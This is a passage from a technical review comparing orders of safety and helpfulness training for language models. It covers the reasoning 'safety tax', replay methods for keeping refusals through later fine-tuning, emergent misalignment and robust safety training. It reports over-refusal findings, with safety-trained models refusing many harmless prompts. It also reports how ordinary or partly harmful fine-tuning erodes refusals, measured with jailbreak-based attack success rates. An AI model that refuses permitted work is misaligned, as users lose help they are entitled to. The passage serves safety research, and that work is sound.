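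$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S{\to}H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

Persistence is 1 if the helpfulness stage removed none of the safety gain, and 0 if the model is no safer than one that never had the safety stage. For Llama with β at 0.05, the average safety scores were 2.39 for S→H, 1.495 for H and 2.46 for S, so persistence was (2.39 − 1.495)/(2.46 − 1.495), or 93%.

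When helpfulness training followed safety training, the four models kept an average of 84% of their safety gain at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. When safety training came second, they kept an average of 11% of their helpfulness gain at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.1, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The scores themselves give a fuller picture. The table averages them over the four models and both evaluators, with β at 0.05.

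| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both scores at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

As on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two orders gave similar results. Safety-first scored slightly higher here on both helpfulness and safety, but with β at 0.1 it was slightly more helpful and slightly less safe than safety-last. Safety training had the larger effect whether it came first or last, so its high persistence isn't an advantage of going first.

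Plaut warns that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, and the scores make this a serious possibility. If so, the experiment is a weak test of whether safety survives later training. Helpfulness training left the original models no more helpful than before. They may have had little room to improve, but the safety-trained models had plenty, and they regained less than a fifth of the helpfulness they had lost in safety training. Plaut argues that the KL penalty doesn't explain the weak effect, because it held each stage to its own starting model in the same way, yet the safety stage moved the models much further.

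Every training sequence traded safety against helpfulness. Plaut plotted each model's change in helpfulness against its change in safety, and the points fell along a single downward line that accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once also produced a point on that line. Yet the data included attempts that did well on both, such as those of GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with one of the evaluators.

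Joint training may look poor here because the combined runs had far less data. They used 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the evaluator, while the single-objective runs used between 10,151 and 13,380. Plaut made three passes over the combined data instead of one, but cautions that extra passes don't substitute for more pairs.

The rule for choosing pairs caused another problem. Two attempts can differ by two points on the combined average only if the worse one averages 1 or less. A reckless attempt that finishes the task scores at least 0 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of at least 1.5. A flat refusal typically scores 3 and 0, which also averages 1.5. With those scores, neither could be the rejected answer, so the combined pairs included no examples of a careful, complete attempt preferred to a reckless but complete one or to a refusal. A model would most need those comparisons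 to learn to be both safe and helpful.

Plaut acknowledges other limits. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four models well short of the state of the art, and it doesn't test any explanation of why safety persisted.

### The cost of safety-last for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often add safety training after the reasoning training, and Huang, Hu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this order in *Safety Tax* (2025). They took three released reasoning models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 safety examples.

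The researchers compared two kinds of safety data. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought from a larger reasoning model. The table gives results for their main model, s1.1-32B. Reasoning is average accuracy on three sets of maths and science questions, and harm is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

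| Stage | Reasoning | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain, instead of DirectRefusal | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of sequential pipeline.

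The experiments tested only one order and had no joint run for comparison. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning relative to the model before safety training, so that measure can't show whether another schedule would cause a smaller drop. The final stage was also plain SFT with no reasoning problems, so nothing in the data or the loss protected what the model had learned.

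Later work suggests that much of the loss in reasoning comes from the safety data. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also used just 1,000 examples, but each one includes reasoning about a written safety policy before the refusal. It kept only examples that earned full marks from a GPT-4o judge for safety, relevance and sound reasoning. Across five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose by 40 points and the average reasoning score fell by 1.1, though the largest model's reasoning score rose by 1.3.

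Huang and colleagues had guessed that safety data would harm reasoning less if it resembled the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model s1.1-7B restate the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the restated version lowered it only to 48.7%. The share of safe answers was slightly lower with the restated version, at 96.3% compared with 99.5% for the original.

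Wording explains only part of the loss. Restating STAR-1 raised the score from 40.7% to 44.1%, still well below the model's original 57.8%. In its original form, STAR-1 lowered this model's score by 17 points, whereas Wang and colleagues had found an average drop of 1.1. Xie and colleagues used a different model and a learning rate five times as high, so the size of the drop depends on more than the dataset.

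### Safety data that the model writes itself

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, removed the outside teacher. Their method adds an instruction to each harmful prompt that identifies it as harmful and tells the model to refuse. The model writes its own reasoning and refusal, and it answers harmless prompts as usual. A safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

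The argument for this is that a model's own safe answers are the smallest possible change to its behaviour. Let p be the model's usual distribution of answers to a prompt, α the chance that one of them passes the classifier, and p⁺ the same distribution with the failing answers removed. For any other source r whose answers always pass,

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

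The first term is unavoidable if the model is to be safe. If only 20% of the model's answers pass, it is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. The second term is added to this, and is zero only if the training answers have exactly the distribution p⁺. Using an outside teacher will almost always make the second term positive. So does the instruction to refuse, because that instruction changes which safe answers the model tends to write, so the method isn't exactly optimal on harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues also note that a small KL divergence doesn't by itself guarantee good benchmark scores.

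The experiments covered seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell below gives reasoning accuracy, then a safety failure rate, the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate.

| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% / 48.2% | 40.6% / 43.9% | 41.7% / 41.9% | 44.0% / 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% / 22.6% | 74.3% / 26.1% | 74.6% / 20.4% | 77.2% / 5.1% |
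| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% / 19.6% | 78.0% / 23.0% | 78.6% / 15.4% | 78.4% / 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7% / 39.1% | 62.9% / 28.9% | 64.5% / 13.6% | 67.6% / 19.1% |

ThinkSafe changed reasoning accuracy by between −1.0 and +3.5 points across all seven models, and it had the lowest failure rate on six of them. On the seventh, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 was safer but lowered reasoning accuracy by three points. Training safety last therefore doesn't have to reduce reasoning accuracy much.

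The DirectRefusal column is almost as strong as evidence against an unavoidable safety tax. The data that had lowered s1.1-32B's score by 31 points lowered Qwen3-4B's by only 0.2, and Qwen3-8B's score rose by almost 2. Lee and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters for every method, while Huang and colleagues updated all the weights, which may explain much of the difference. DirectRefusal instead led the models to refuse harmless requests. Qwen3-4B refused 32.0% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, and Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6%.

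Swapping safety data between two small models gives the clearest evidence that mismatched data does harm. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on safety data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size, but only 0.5 points when trained on its own data.

However, ThinkSafe already mixes the two kinds of training to some extent, because its data includes harmless prompts. In one variant, the researchers penalised drift from the original model on those prompts. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score rose from 44.0% to 45.5%, slightly above its starting point, and its failure rate fell from 29.7% to 26.4%. The same kind of penalty let staged training match joint training in the earlier example of a model with one adjustable number.

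The safety gains may be somewhat inflated, because versions of Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged most of the test answers. The method also relies on a model that can already recognise harm, so it may not work on a base model with no safety training.

### Why safety training often has the larger effect

In these experiments, safety training usually reduces helpfulness more than helpfulness training reduces safety, whichever comes first. This may be because safety data often carries a stronger signal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the first stage produced a margin of 14.1 for harmlessness and only 0.6 for helpfulness, and harmlessness persisted while helpfulness accuracy fell. The pattern was similar on HelpSteer2, with no safety objective. Verbosity reached a margin of 4.0 and later lost 6.7% of it, while coherence reached 0.9 and lost 22.2%.

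Percentages make the stronger objective's loss look smaller, though. In absolute terms, verbosity lost slightly more, 0.273 against 0.205. Signal strength also can't explain the HH-RLHF result. The first stage raised accuracy to similar levels, 67.0% for harmlessness and 66.1% for helpfulness, but helpfulness then lost more than twice as much margin as harmlessness.

How researchers build the datasets explains more of the results than the order of training does. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5%, probably because most of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data were harmless. In the agent experiments, helpfulness training alone raised the safety score slightly, from 1.35 to 1.48. The helpfulness data didn't conflict with safety in either case, so it isn't surprising that training on it didn't reduce safety. Safety training alone,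 by contrast, cut the agents' helpfulness from 2.22 to 1.48. On HH-RLHF, where the data for each objective did conflict with the other objective, performance on both fell.

Plaut's related hypothesis is that safety and helpfulness overlap for agents, so a safety-trained model may already be near a local optimum for helpfulness. For example, an agent that asks for a missing dose is acting safely and also making progress on the task. If this hypothesis is right, the 84% figure may not apply to chat models, where the safe answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal.

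Refusing may also just be easy to learn. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each of three safety datasets. The share of safe answers rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, close to the results with about 1,000 examples. They suggest that such training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. But the model learned to refuse too broadly, and answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 100%. When the team increased the DirectRefusal set from 100 to 600 examples, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%.

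This explains how a short safety stage at the end can undo so much helpfulness, and why developers might want to stop it early or include harmless prompts. One of the three datasets, R1-ACT, contains both harmless and harmful requests. After training on all 959 examples, the model answered 81.2% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples.

But a behaviour that is easy to learn can also be easy to lose. Huang and colleagues started with a Qwen assistant that gave harmful answers to 16.7% of their test prompts, and reasoning training alone raised that to 60.4%.

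## Do refusals survive later training, and how much mixed-in safety data keeps them?

Refusals can fade even when the later training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Llama 2 models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data.

The size of the loss varies widely. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 7B a separate safety stage and then fine-tuned copies of it on three harmless tasks. Afterwards, the copy trained on GSM8K maths problems answered 66.0% of harmful prompts, the copy trained on Python code answered 46.4%, and the copy trained to label film reviews as positive or negative answered 6.2%. Plaut's tool-using agents kept 84% of their safety gain through later helpfulness training.

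Interleaving is the simplest remedy, and most of the research on it asks how much safety data a later stage needs.

### How many safety examples it takes

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that safety examples amounting to about 3% of the instruction data made Llama models much safer, but adding too many increased over-refusal.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the same safety dataset in smaller increments. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, chosen either at random or by a method described below. The harm score runs from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe), and the attack success rate is measured on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful prompts strengthened with jailbreak techniques.

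| Safety examples added | Relative to ordinary data | Harm score, random / chosen | Attack success, random / chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 / 2.07 | 50.7% / 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 / 1.59 | 38.7% / 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 / 1.19 | 27.4% / 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 / 0.80 | 14.4% / 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 / 0.61 | 8.7% / 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 / 0.53 | 7.1% / 6.3% |

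The first 250 random examples cut the harm score by 60%, while increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 barely changed it. But over-refusal kept rising as the researchers added more examples.

Pham and colleagues present this as a way to prevent forgetting, but they identify their starting model only as Llama 2 7B, the name of the base model, which has no trained refusals to lose. The table may therefore show how fast a model learns to refuse rather than how well it retains refusals. In a smaller test they ran on other models, going from 50 to 100 random examples lowered the harm score of the Llama 3 base model by 14%, from 2.09 to 1.80, and that of the safety-trained Llama 3 Instruct by 35%, from 1.28 to 0.83. Added examples seem to reduce harm more when the model has already learned to refuse.

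### Which examples to mix in

To find out which examples help most, Pham and colleagues sorted the safety data into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests lowered the harm score the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same for all four types.

The "chosen" examples in the table are all of this type, drawn equally from each category of harm. By interpolation, 150 chosen examples did about as well as 200 random ones. At 500 examples the choice hardly mattered, so careful selection is mainly useful to a team with very little safety data. The researchers' best result at 100 examples came from a different method, which picked the refusals most similar to known examples of each harm category. It cut the harm score by 41%. (The abstract gives the extra data as 0.05%, but 100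 examples in 20,000 is 0.5%.)

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) ended up removing refusals from their mix. They were trying to prevent another kind of damage, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on subtly bad answers in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 assistants on 5,400 subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, interleaved with harmless requests and good answers from WildGuardMix, a general dataset.

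They either drew the added examples at random or ranked them by

$$s=\frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}-L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

Here L is a model's average loss per token on the example's answer, and the bar marks an average over several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant ε stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the normal model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, it scores about 0.5. A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer, so training on it should push a model away from misalignment. None of the misaligned models was trained on data from the field being tested.

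Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and mixing them in made the models give incoherent answers to general questions more often. The researchers therefore dropped any answer that had a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

The misalignment and incoherence rates in the table are averages over the four fields. The rate before each slash is for random examples, and the rate after it is for selected ones. The maths column comes from a separate experiment. In it, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, interspersed with batches of random WildGuardMix examples.

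| Data added | Misaligned, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Maths accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.3% | 90.7% |
| 1% | 10.1% / 9.6% | 12.1% / 11.9% | 20.9% / 21.8% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% / 1.0% | 18.5% / 13.4% | 5.2% / 4.5% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 1.2% / 0.5% | 29.6% / 12.8% | 1.6% / 0.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 0.4% / 0.2% | 26.4% / 13.4% | 1.0% / 0.3% | 92.7% |

Adding 5%, or 270 examples, removed most of the misalignment in both model sizes, though the larger model needed more data to get misalignment below 2%. At a 20% share, randomly chosen examples also raised the 7B model's rate of incoherent answers to almost 30%. Selecting the examples instead avoided this increase.

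Interleaving didn't stop the models from learning what the fine-tuning data taught. At every share of added data, the 7B models gave bad answers in the field they were fine-tuned on about 35% to 36% of the time, the same as with no added data. This counts as a success because a company that offers fine-tuning needs to know that its safeguard won't block what a customer is teaching the model. Interleaving also didn't clearly reduce maths accuracy.

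These are mostly single runs, and the test questions were open-ended, not requests for dangerous help. The results are good evidence that a little general data preserves a model's overall character, but weaker evidence about refusals. Pham and colleagues' finding in favour of refusal examples is more direct evidence on that question.

### Replay against other ways to protect the first stage

Kaczér and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, measured on the fine-tuning data. It brought misalignment in the 7B model below 2%, but roughly halved how often the model picked up the in-field behaviour. On an artificial task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings, plain fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy, while the model with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. Interleaving did not cause this failure. On a more realistic task, answering questions about Faroese texts, the penalty slightly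 improved accuracy. A KL penalty probably hinders learning most when the new task requires answers that were very improbable under the original model.

Alssum and colleagues ran a broader comparison of six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Their first stage used 10,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Methods that replay old data kept safety examples equal in number to 5% of the new task's data, or 250 for maths and film reviews and 500 for code.

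- **DER** (dark experience replay) stores the safety-trained model's raw scores for every possible next token in its refusals, and penalises the new model for departing from them.
- **Refresh Learning** replays safety examples and adds a small unlearning step before each update.
- **A-GEM** doesn't train on the old examples directly. When an update would raise the loss on them, it removes the part of the update that does so.
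- **EWC** (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety.
- **LwF** (learning without forgetting) keeps the model's internal activations on the new task close to those of the safety-trained model.
- **MagMax** merges the weights from the two stages afterwards.

Each cell gives the attack success rate on harmful prompts, then the score on the new task.

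| Method | Keeps safety examples | Maths | Code | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 66.0% / 24.8% | 46.4% / 20.7% | 6.2% / 95.4% |
| DER | Yes | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.5% / 18.9% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| Refresh Learning | Yes | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.0% / 20.1% | 0.2% / 87.3% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% / 22.6% | 0.4% / 20.7% | 1.6% / 95.4% |
| EWC | No | 44.8% / 23.8% | 8.7% / 8.5% | 1.6% / 92.2% |
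| LwF | No | 2.7% / 20.4% | 4.3% / 18.9% | 2.1% / 94.5% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% / 22.8% | 9.3% / 14.6% | 2.2% / 90.4% |

The three methods with access to old safety examples kept attack success below 2% on every task, but lowered maths scores by up to three points. A-GEM removes only the part of an update that conflicts with the old safety examples, and this lowered attack success after maths training from 66.0% to 0.9%. Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, so the conflicting part is small, but it can evidently do a lot of damage over thousands of updates.

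The researchers then made 10% of the fine-tuning data harmful. DER held attack success to between 1.7% and 5.9%. Ordinary interleaving in the style of Bianchi and colleagues, which they tested only in this harder setting, held it to between 5.8% and 7.2%. A-GEM's rate rose to 16.6% on maths, because refusing and complying are now directly opposed. LwF's rates on all three tasks are identical to those in the test with harmless data, which looks like a copying error. Its rate on maths rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data.

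Even in this setting, DER needed little safety data. On the maths task, 3.5% of attacks succeeded with 50 safety examples (1% of the fine-tuning set), 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, 14.4% of attacks still succeeded after adding 1.25% safety data. The tests and methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But Alssum and colleagues' model had certainly been through a safety stage already, and preserving refusals probably takes less data than teaching a model to refuse.

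Replay may increase over-refusal. After training on the partly harmful data, the DER models refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues don't report the rate before fine-tuning, so some of this over-refusal may come from the original safety stage. They also replayed only refusals, although half of the prompts in that stage were harmless. Replaying both halves might have kept the model safe with fewer needless refusals.

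### When the original safety data are missing

Anyone who fine-tunes someone else's model faces a more basic obstacle. Interleaving in its usual form reuses the original safety data, and developers rarely publish those data even when they release the weights. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around this by having the model write a substitute:

1. Prompt the released model to write questions on safety topics, and discard those that are trivial, repetitive or off the subject.
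2. Have the same model answer them.
3. Use a separate safety classifier to find the unsafe answers, usually under 10% of the total, and rewrite them as safe ones.
4. Make this material 10% of the fine-tuning data, half of it from the rewritten cases if there are enough.

They fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks covering maths, common sense and medicine. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on four safety test sets.

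| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.3% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.0% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 43.4% |
| The model's original data | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 13.7% |

Substituting a public safety dataset is risky. Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models far less safe than adding no safety data, and Aegis made OLMo 2 slightly less safe. Fang and colleagues blame weak verification and narrow coverage in the public datasets.

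They also conclude that the model's own examples are a reliable stand-in for the original data. They could check this only on OLMo 2, whose developers published the training data. But OLMo 2 gave harmful responses just 1% of the time even with no protection, so the test could barely distinguish a good substitute from a poor one. GR-SAP can also make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. On WildJailbreak, one of the safety sets, Llama 3 gave harmful responses 10.5% of the time before fine-tuning on maths and under 1% after fine-tuning with GR-SAP, because the rewritten answers had taught it to refuse requests it used to accept.

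The method mostly lowered task accuracy by less than a point, but Mistral dropped about nine points on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and four on medical questions.

A second objection to interleaving is that the developer has to choose the share of safety data before knowing how much the new task will erode safety. GR-SAP's theory doesn't remove this problem. It bounds the loss of safety by a term that shrinks as the share grows, plus terms for the mismatch between the substitute and the original data, but it doesn't identify a sufficient share for a particular task. The share needed can vary widely by task. With 5% random data, Kaczér and colleagues' 32B model was misaligned 0.8% of the time after training on code and 11.3% after training on medical advice. Measuring safety during training and adjusting the balance, as Safe RLHF does with its multiplier, would address this,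 but it takes more work than mixing two datasets.

### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

Defenders of staged training can reply that the type of later training matters more than whether it includes safety data. *On-policy* training uses answers the model has just written, as reinforcement learning normally does, while ordinary SFT uses answers from people or other models.

*Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen assistants on one task at a time and measured the average drop in score on the others, which included two safety tests. After SFT on answers from a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama dropped 28 points on the other tasks when it was trained on instruction following, 39 when it was trained on general knowledge and 36 when it was trained on arithmetic puzzles. With GRPO, it dropped 3.4 points when trained on instruction following and did not drop when trained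 on either of the other two.

The explanation starts from the fact that SFT minimises the KL divergence from the ideal model to the one in training, known as forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, the reverse KL of the earlier sections. Forward KL is very large wherever the ideal model gives answers to which the trained model assigns almost no probability. SFT therefore sharply raises the probability of unfamiliar answers, and since probabilities must add up to one, other answers become less likely, including ones the model learned earlier. In on-policy training, an answer that the model never writes produces no update, so training mainly shifts probability among answers the model already gives.

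This contradicts the common intuition that reverse KL should cause more forgetting because it concentrates on one kind of answer and abandons the rest. The researchers compared the two in a simulation with bell curves. When a single curve represented the whole model, the intuition held, and reverse KL lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old behaviour, against 0.64 for forward KL. They then gave the model two curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, which is closer to a real language model. Reverse KL moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old curve. When the new target was much further away, reverse KL began to cause forgetting as well.

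Tests on real models support this account. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, and models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also forgot much less than models trained with SFT. The on-policy data is therefore the most likely cause. The model also has to generate new answers during training. SFT on answers it had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on new answers generated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

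Interleaving can also use the original model's answers to the added prompts. When Kaczér and colleagues tried this at the 20% share, the 7B model gave incoherent answers about 15% of the time, half the rate with WildGuardMix's own answers.

It is uncertain how well this protects refusals in particular, because *Retaining by Doing* averages safety scores with scores in maths and other subjects. Its rewards also came from automatic checks for correct answers, which don't favour compliance with dangerous requests. A reward for helpfulness might favour it, as in Seawell and colleagues' compassion experiment, where GRPO did more damage than SFT.

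### Making the first stage harder to undo

All of these remedies depend on the person who runs the later training. A developer who releases a model's weights can't make anyone interleave safety data or train on-policy. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the safety stage itself. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model that would still be safe after the worst small change that later training could make:

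$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The model in training is π, and Q is any model that later fine-tuning might turn it into. The limit ρ caps how far Q can drift from π, averaged over prompts. The reward r measures safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones.

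Searching through every possible Q would be hopeless, but the worst one has an exact form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−r/λ) and rescales, which makes bad answers more likely. This is the familiar RLHF solution with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting it turns the first part of the objective into

$$-\lambda\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

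A smaller λ corresponds to a larger allowed drift and puts more weight on the worst answers. As λ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward, and FRPO becomes GRPO.

Suppose model A answers a dangerous prompt perfectly 99% of the time, for a reward of 1, and disastrously 1% of the time, for a reward of 0. Model B always gives a decent answer worth 0.9. GRPO ranks A higher because its average reward is 0.99. With λ at 0.2, FRPO scores A at 0.82 and B at 0.90, so it ranks B higher. FRPO weights A's rare failures heavily because later training could easily make them common.

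Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B assistants on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. They chose λ by measuring how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a model before its general helpfulness collapses. Both methods initially produced similarly safe models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or GSM8K with no further protection and tested them on HarmBench, which measures the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful its answers are.

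After training on Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more HarmBench requests than any other model in the comparison. On StrongREJECT, they matched Llama-3-RR, a model that had unlearned unsafe content. After training on GSM8K, they were safer than their GRPO counterparts on both benchmarks, and the gap was larger for Mistral. Llama-3-RR was safer still. The researchers show these results only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. The FRPO models still became less safe, but more slowly.

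The models still learned from the new training. Mistral reached 56.2% on GSM8K after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO. FRPO also protected skills unrelated to safety. When the researchers trained a Qwen maths model and then fine-tuned it on code, its maths accuracy fell from 73% to 42% with GRPO and to 65% with the best FRPO setting.

FRPO did less well when the later stage rewarded helpfulness directly. The researchers trained the Mistral models by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, and every version became less safe as its answers grew longer and more detailed, even though this training was on-policy. A smaller λ preserved more safety but gained less helpfulness. Most of the versions, including GRPO, lay along a single Pareto front, so FRPO changed the balance between safety and helpfulness here without improving the trade-off. The researchers did not fine-tune on deliberately harmful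 data, so their results concern accidental erosion more than attacks.

FRPO can also be combined with interleaving. In a further test, the researchers took 5% of their safety prompts, about 100, had the trained models write new answers to them, and added these to the GSM8K data. FRPO with this small replay set kept more of its safety reward than any other method they tried.

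## Staged, mixed and merged training compared on the same data

A small share of safety data can preserve refusals through a later stage, but that doesn't show whether developers should mix safety and helpfulness training from the start. Supporters of mixing make the stronger claim that the same examples balance safety and helpfulness better when the model trains on them together. A fair test would give each schedule the same examples, amount of training and tuning effort.

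None of the joint-training results so far meets that standard. ALRIGHT balanced two losses rather than safety and helpfulness, Safe RLHF was not compared with a staged model trained by the same method, and Plaut's combined runs used far fewer pairs.

### A direct comparison on SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* comes closest to a fair test. The researchers took safety prompts from SafeRLHF and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2, and had a Llama 3 SFT model answer each prompt 16, 32 or 64 times. They scored the answers with a reward model and made one DPO pair from each set, with the highest-scoring safe answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring unsafe answer as the rejected one. If every answer was safe, they used the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. They then trained the model on one objective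 after the other, or on both at once.

In the table, harmlessness is the share of prompts from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, that received an answer Llama Guard 3 classified as harmless. Helpfulness is a win rate on AlpacaEval, where the starting model scores 50%.

| Samples per prompt | Staged: harmless / helpful | Mixed: harmless / helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.81% / 39.56% | 99.52% / 54.41% |
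| 32 | 97.88% / 34.40% | 99.61% / 53.04% |
| 64 | 97.50% / 46.39% | 99.42% / 54.33% |

With 32 or 64 samples, the mixed model was both more helpful and more harmless than the staged one. With 16 samples, it was 15 points more helpful and 0.3 points less harmless. This is the clearest result in favour of mixing from any comparison on the same data.

The staged models' low helpfulness is hard to explain. Training on helpfulness alone raised the win rate to 68.32%, yet every staged model ended below 50%. According to the paper's appendix, its main experiments trained harmlessness first, so these models should have finished with helpfulness training. Their scores look more like those of models trained on safety last, where the final stage undoes earlier helpfulness training.

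The comparison controls well for data and compute. Each training phase used the same learning rate and batch size and made three passes over its data. Tuning is the weak point, because the researchers report only one setting for each schedule. The staged win rate varied by 12 points across the three sample sizes, while the mixed one varied by less than 1.5. A different KL coefficient or stopping earlier might have helped the staged models considerably. Models trained on either schedule scored close to 100% on AdvBench, so the scores barely distinguish them on safety. The researchers didn't test for over-refusal.

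### A second dataset without the advantage

Mixing lost its advantage when the same researchers combined SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback. For the ordinary DPO runs, they used publicly released answers instead of sampling their own. The last three rows of the table use data from MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), their method for building prompts that combine a safe request with a dangerous one.

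| Data and schedule | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, safety-first | 56.53% | 72.29% | 64.41% |
| Ordinary pairs, safety-last | 75.07% | 62.36% | 68.72% |
| Ordinary pairs, mixed | 56.15% | 71.05% | 63.60% |
| Ordinary pairs, separate models merged | 60.38% | 67.32% | 63.85% |
| MORA, safety-first | 99.26% | 73.23% | 86.25% |
| MORA, safety-last | 99.79% | 64.38% | 82.09% |
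| MORA, mixed | 96.54% | 79.13% | 87.84% |

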